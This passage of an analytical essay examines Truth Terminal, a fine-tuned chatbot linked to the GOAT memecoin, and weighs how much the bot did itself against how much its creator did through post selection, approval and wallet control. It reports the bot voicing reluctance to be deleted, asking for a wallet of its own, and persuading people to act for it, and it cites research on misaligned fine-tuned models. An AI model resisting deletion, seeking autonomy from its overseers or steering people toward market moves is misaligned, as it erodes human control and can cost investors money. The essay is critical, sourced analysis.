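That weakness matters most for what Dodge calls Ayrey's "memetic theory of alignment". Ayrey expects the large companies to fail at controlling AI, and would rather produce enough benevolent AIs to outweigh the bad ones. Upward Spiral's customers would each shape their own. An indigenous community could train one on its stories and oral traditions, or a region's residents could make one focused on looking after the land. He says such AIs would together be safer than "a couple of monoliths owned by big labs".

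The worry about monoliths has some merit. Lopez-Sola and colleagues surveyed eight models from six companies on 119 positions about human nature, morality and reality, and the models agreed on about half of them. On the questionnaire about the world, the models' average was lower than the human average on every scale, and they differed from each other less than people do. If most of the world consults a handful of systems that share blind spots, everyone can end up making the same mistake.

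But the same finding is a problem for his remedy. A community that can't afford to train a model from scratch will fine-tune an existing one, as Ayrey did with Llama. If thousands of communities start from the same few models, they may get thousands of different voices and the same faults underneath. Sheer numbers may not decide much either. In Ko and Geiping's debates some models pulled harder than others, so a few forceful bad AIs could in principle sway many pliable good ones. (Their study measured style and expressed opinions in debates between two models, so this is only a suggestion.)

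One objection to tools for tuning a model to a community's values is that they will tune it to anyone's. Tice and colleagues acknowledge this about their own method and add that it is true of every way of shaping a model's values. Ayrey's case illustrates the problem unusually well because he wasn't trying to make a harmful model. One person with a coding error made a model that he calls misaligned, and it went on to move markets. Somebody making one deliberately would presumably take more care.

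Dodge answers that locking AI down is "a fantasy", so bad tuning will happen whether or not anyone encourages the good kind. This is the strongest point in favour of the theory. If powerful models will be freely modifiable anyway, helping well-meaning people to modify them has little downside and may do some good. But if governments and companies can still restrict the most dangerous models, a campaign for everyone to tune their own makes that harder.

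More good AIs can plausibly drown out a bad one when the danger is propaganda or a poisonous online culture, which is where Ayrey's experience lies. They would be much less useful against an AI that helps someone attack a power grid, because they would have to detect the attack and stop it, and neither text explains how they would do that.

Repairing a misaligned model can take little training, but that only helps if the person in charge of the model wants to repair it. Wang and colleagues brought their misaligned GPT-4o almost entirely back to normal with about 120 examples of secure code. Ayrey also reports progress. He says that in the Upward Spiral forum, where the bot talks with people versed in child development and AI consciousness, it is often "sweet" and keeps offering him its money. Neither of the texts that report this includes measurements, and a friendly conversation can make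 a model behave better for as long as it lasts. Lopez-Sola and colleagues found that several models refused more harmful requests after a long open-ended chat with a copy of themselves, even though the models had not been changed.

### The mirror and the child

Ayrey is more cautious about what people see in chatbots. He warned Agnew against treating them as though they had souls, and told her that people don't realise they are "speaking to a mirror of sorts". He doesn't object to people having relationships with chatbots, provided they understand what they are dealing with.

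Interviews that the research organisation Eleos AI conducted with Claude Opus 4 for Anthropic's system card support Ayrey's view. Small changes in the questions could get the model to declare "I am a person", or to describe systems like itself as sophisticated pattern-matchers, so someone who already held either belief could have it confirmed. The model doesn't only reflect the user, though. Two copies of Claude talking with no human present still drift towards bliss, so the model has tendencies of its own. But a user who sees only one conversation can't easily tell those tendencies from a reflection of their own beliefs.

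When Ayrey first switched on Truth Terminal, he said, it generated messages about not wanting to be deleted and feeling sad when he turned it off after playing with it. The model was trained on his own chats, so it closely mirrored him, and he knew how it worked. Even so, its remarks were personal enough that he lost sleep and had "a bit of an existential crisis".

It is odd, then, that he also describes the bot as a child. Agnew seems to have made the comparison first. She remarked that a child also learns by mirroring its parents, and he replied with his line about the teenage boy who reasons like a toddler. The two images fit together well enough as descriptions of learning. But a child also has its own interests and grows up, and by the time of the Pirate Wires profile Ayrey was describing the bot that way too. He hoped to bring in a specialist in childhood trauma, and that the bot, once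 past its "teenagehood", would choose to become an investor and sit on his board.

Dodge writes that Ayrey is "at least committed to the bit", which leaves open how far he believes it. His own theory suggests he may have another reason for talking this way. He told Dodge that treating the bot with dignity was a way of "culture bombing the future", because later models will read the story of a man who was kind to a badly behaved AI. On that view, the child is a character in training data, and Ayrey can tell the story without believing the bot has feelings. But people read the story too, and he has warned about people mistaking a mirror for a person.

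## Who acted, the bot or its maker

The popular version of the story developed on X in the week after the endorsement. The account AISafetyMemes wrote that Marc Andreessen had sent an AI agent $50,000 to "help it escape into the wild", and that the agent had now spawned a coin worth $150 million and would soon be a millionaire. Another user, @vulturecorso, objected that the AI "didn't plan or manipulate anyone" and that people had sent it memecoins for free. Marlon Ettinger identified both writers in *Is an AI that developed its own meme-based religion...*, a Daily Dot article from that week.

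Several people and one program influenced what happened between the model's first draft of a post and the money reaching the wallet, and the two accounts on X disagree about which of them mattered.

### Writing the posts

Ayrey says that the bot "writes all of its own tweets" and that he does not "inject messaging into its prompting". He was responding to a sell-off that began on 20 October 2024, when the bot misspelled "groups" as "grouops" and some traders took the typo as proof of a human author. The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token* reports that GOAT fell nearly 60%, to 21 cents. Ayrey explained that the bot's spelling gets worse the longer it reads X in one session, because it starts to imitate what it has read. His explanation accurately describes how language models behave, and a typo is weak evidence of a human author.

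Andreessen had wondered about the same thing in the summer. ChainCatcher's *a16z Talks GOAT* (2024) is a translated and reorganised transcript of a podcast in which he discussed the bot with his business partner Ben Horowitz. One of the hosts (evidently Andreessen, though the transcript gives some of the lines to Horowitz) describes messaging Ayrey privately for months, suspecting that Ayrey was a comic genius in disguise. Ayrey sent him the logs of the bot's conversations, which convinced him that the model was producing the jokes, since Ayrey would have needed a great deal of free time to write them all. Logs supplied by Ayrey are not independent evidence, but faking them would have been much harder than running the model.

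So the model very probably wrote the words, but other people had a lot of influence on the subject. The bot read the replies it got on X, and once traders owned GOAT, they tagged the bot constantly. Squiffs, in *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts its Own Memecoin*, quotes Ayrey's complaint that "100% of all of its probability branches right now are coin shilling". A branch is one possible continuation of the text, and shilling means promoting something for gain. CoinDesk's *Crypto Degens Baited an Experimental AI Bot Into Promoting a Memecoin* (2024) suggests that the bot absorbed the traders' posts into its training data. Ayrey's remark about spelling suggests a simpler explanation, that the posts were in the text the model was reading and it continued in the same vein without retraining.

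### Choosing and approving them

Ayrey told Agnew how he works with the model: "I select branches on this, find the salient parts and create completions". The operator generates several continuations, keeps one, and generates several more from there. In a hypothetical case with four continuations at each step, an operator who chose five times would select one of 1,024 possible texts without writing any of it. Ayrey's choices could therefore shape much of the bot's character even if the bot wrote all of its own posts.

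He also controlled what was published. In July 2024, according to CoinDesk, he said that he approved the bot's posts on X before they went out, but that its thinking, replies and memories were its own. By October he was describing his role a little differently. Ettinger reports him saying that he had the log-in details but did not post, and that he had deleted only two posts, both of the goatse image. If he had approved every post in advance, he should not have needed to delete any, so he had either relaxed the check by then or approved the pictures and changed his mind. The two deletions are a poor measure of his influence because they leave out everything he chose not to post.

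The Information says the bot hyped GOAT without prompting from Ayrey. CoinDesk reproduces a post dated 10 October in which the bot calls Goatseus Maximus "a great meme that i am happy to see take off". Ayrey's public question and the bot's endorsement came the next day. The Information's account is therefore wrong about the endorsement, though it fits the first praise as far as the public record shows. If the July arrangement still held, Ayrey approved both posts.

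Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel* suggests that Ayrey may have steered the bot more actively. Hundreds of people had been pitching their tokens to the bot for months, and the article's best guess is that Ayrey nudged it towards Andreessen. That guess is weak, because Andreessen says he found the bot and began talking to it himself. Ayrey's public question is better evidence that he nudged the bot, though towards GOAT rather than Andreessen.

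### The coin and the wallet

An unknown person issued GOAT, at a cost of under $2 according to CoinDesk. Ayrey denies that he was that person. His denial can't be checked directly, but the distribution of the coins supports it. Blockworks found that the ten largest holders had about 10.1% of the supply, while Ayrey and the bot together had about 0.3%, all of it gifts. That matches the holdings he disclosed, 3.18 million out of roughly a billion coins. A person who launches a coin to get rich would normally keep far more, although blockchain records do not show who owns an unlabelled wallet.

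Ayrey held the bot's money. Ettinger found from the wallet records that when Andreessen's grant arrived, whoever controlled the wallet moved most of the bitcoin through a series of other wallets. Ettinger could not tell how the bot interacted with the wallet, if it did at all. In ChainCatcher's transcript, Andreessen acknowledges that giving the bot a grant was in effect sending money to Ayrey.

Ayrey tells a story in which the bot, frustrated that it couldn't make pictures, negotiates with him and pays him $1,000 of the grant to build it an image generator. The model may well have generated such a request. But Ayrey controlled the wallet, so he also decided whether to accept the bot's offer, and he paid the money to himself.

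The bot posted on 23 October that it had "no personal autonomy, because I have no wallet", according to the cryptocurrency news site Unchained. Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, asked whether its creator fully controlled the existing wallet and offered to help set up one the bot could control. A model's statements about itself are weak evidence, but the bot's post matches Ayrey's disclosure two days earlier that he managed the wallet.

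The contents of the wallet also weaken the "AI millionaire" headline. On 24 October, Unchained valued them at about $1.4 million in GOAT and $8 million in other tokens, including Fartcoin, so about 85% of the bot's fortune was in coins other than GOAT, the one that had made it famous. Ayrey had already said he was not trading, and @vulturecorso pointed out that the money was not trading profit from Andreessen's $50,000.

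### The RUSSELL trade

Somebody did make a well-timed trade around one of the bot's posts. Instead of answering Armstrong's question about the wallet, the bot asked him what species "Russell" was. Traders guessed that Russell was Armstrong's dog and bought a dog-themed memecoin called RUSSELL, whose price jumped. (The LessWrong account calls this a brief endorsement and dates it to 21 October, but Unchained's report from that week has only a question, asked on the 23rd.)

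Protos' *Did 'AI' Truth Terminal just pump and dump a coin named $RUSSELL?* describes a purchase, large for such a small coin, in the minutes before the bot's post. The buyer then sold as the price rose. The article does not identify the buyer, who may have been feeding the name to the bot and betting on a response, or may have known what the bot was about to post. Nothing links the purchase to Ayrey. The second possibility is a risk of human approval, which can stop a bad post but also means that at least one person can know about a market-moving post before everyone else.

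### How the press told it

| Source | The bot's part | Ayrey's part |
|---|---|---|
| Squiffs, The Defiant | "controlled entirely by artificial intelligence" | One of the "initial operators" still behind it |
| CoinDesk, 16 October | Endorsed a coin that someone else had issued | Approves its posts |
| Blockworks, Lightspeed newsletter | Made an "apparently independent choice" | Its surprised developer |
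| Blockworks, 0xResearch newsletter | Writes the posts | Approves them and probably steers |
| Horowitz and Andreessen, episode page, 22 October | An "autonomous chatbot" that posts "independently" | Its developer |
| The Information, late 2024 | Hyped the coin unprompted | Built it and released it on X |

The press had reported by 16 October that Ayrey approved the posts, so anyone who later claimed the bot acted independently could have known this. The careful accounts also contain mistakes. CoinDesk's opening describes GOAT as a token the bot "was trained to endorse", but Ayrey trained the bot months before the coin existed.

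The pages promoting the podcast overstate the bot's role more than the conversation does. a16z crypto's *AI bots & memecoins* advertises a "bitcoin-wielding LLM", although Ayrey held the bitcoin. According to the firm's main page, the grant sparked the bot's ambition to launch a token, while according to The Ben & Marc Show's *How An AI Bot Became a Crypto Millionaire*, it inspired the anonymous developer to create GOAT. The main page has the order wrong, because Andreessen offered the money after the bot had sent him plans that included a cryptocurrency.

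In the conversation itself, the hosts acknowledge that the bot could not issue a coin and that someone they did not know had done it. They still credit the bot's marketing with creating $300 million in value. The story was also useful to them, because they go on to argue that cryptocurrency would let machines pay one another and that American regulators are standing in the way.

By December, the business magazine Fortune (2024), citing the cryptocurrency site Decrypt, had credited a chatbot with the idea for Fartcoin and an unidentified person with creating the coin.

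### Speculation or persuasion

Sceptics think this story is about cryptocurrency and has very little to do with AI. In their account, a stranger made a coin, traders bid it up, and some of them gave coins to a bot because they hoped to profit from its attention. Protos called the popular version "fake news" and thought that Ayrey and Andreessen had knowingly played up a good storyline. Traders had also been paying for a connection with AI well before Truth Terminal existed. Squiffs compares GOAT with TURBO, a memecoin launched in May 2023 and billed as the work of an AI, which was worth $481 million when GOAT was worth $19 million.

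One counterargument is that a bot does not need a wallet if it can get people to act for it. Ayrey told Agnew that the model had persuaded him "through the sheer force of its humor and stickiness" to do things on its behalf. By then a famous investor had given it money and the head of an exchange had offered it a wallet. If a more capable system could get that kind of help for a harmful purpose, the fact that humans carried out each step would be little comfort.

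A bot can influence events by persuading people, but Truth Terminal is a messy example because everyone who helped had their own reasons. Ayrey wanted a collaborator. Andreessen's firm was already giving small grants to hobbyists doing similar experiments, as he mentions in the podcast, and the traders wanted a coin that would go up. Influence often works by appealing to what people already want, so the bot may still have persuaded them, but it is hard to say how much would have happened without it.

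@vulturecorso's rebuttal also goes too far in calling the people who made memes of the bot's output "unrelated". In its July pitch to Andreessen, the bot had proposed a token that only people who had engaged with it enough could buy. Squiffs reports that users responded by "farming" interactions with it. The activity later declined, but the bot had attracted speculators three months before GOAT. In a Backrooms conversation that Ettinger quotes, the bot also produced something that looks like a plan, with goals that include "token launch to get $5MM", planting forests and writing fart jokes. The bot never launched that token, and someone else created GOAT.

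The sceptics are right about the money. The model's persuasiveness is harder to judge, mainly because Ayrey chose among its outputs, by his own account favouring novelty. The episode shows what a model and a talented editor can together get people to do. Finding out how persuasive the model was alone would require comparing its unselected posts with the ones Ayrey picked.

### The hack of October 2024

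Ayrey lost control of his own X account on 29 October 2024. Over several days, posts from the account promoted six scam memecoins, according to *ZachXBT's latest investigation* (ZachXBT, 2024), a translated thread. ZachXBT, a pseudonymous investigator who traces payments on blockchains, puts the takings at $2.178 million.

A man who holds memecoins, runs a bot that moves their prices and then blames a hacker for a run of scams is bound to attract suspicion. ZachXBT's payment trail is the best evidence in Ayrey's favour:

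1. On 30 October a wallet that had been in on the buying of the scam coins sent 169 SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, to a deposit address at an online casino.
2. The same deposit address had received 84 SOL on 15 October from a scam run through the hacked account of Enoshima Aquarium.
3. It had also received 4,868 SOL from a wallet that ZachXBT connects to the hacking of the singer Usher's account in September, and through earlier transfers to that of McDonald's in August.

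ZachXBT accuses a former professional player of the video game Fortnite, known as Serpent, of helping to steal about $3.5 million through more than nine hacked accounts and gambling with the proceeds. The Defiant reported the accusation in November and named Ayrey's account among those compromised. If Ayrey had staged the hack, he would have had to be working with whoever also robbed the followers of an aquarium and a hamburger chain, in one case two months earlier. That is possible but far-fetched. The accusation is unproven, and some of the links depend on matching the timing of deposits and withdrawals, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The money trail also doesn't show how the thief got into the account.

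By these figures, the scammers made about three-fifths of their money through Ayrey's personal account, without needing the bot to write anything. That supports the sceptics, because by late October a recommendation in his name was enough to get people to buy.

### What his coins mean for his word

Ayrey told his followers that he deliberately kept his GOAT holdings low so that greed would not distort his incentives. His 1.25 million coins were a small share of the supply, but the typo scare probably cut their paper value by nearly $400,000. If he still had them all when GOAT's market value peaked at $1.3 billion, they were worth about $1.6 million, which is consistent with the remark in Pirate Wires that he probably became a millionaire.

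During the scare, buyers sold when they suspected that a human was writing the posts, so every assurance that the bot wrote them helped to support the price of Ayrey's coins. He may have been telling the truth, and Andreessen's reading of the logs supports him, but this part of his testimony most needs outside confirmation. His admissions that he approved the posts, picked among the branches and managed the wallet deserve more trust. He had nothing obvious to gain from them, and each one made the bot look less independent to the people buying the coin.
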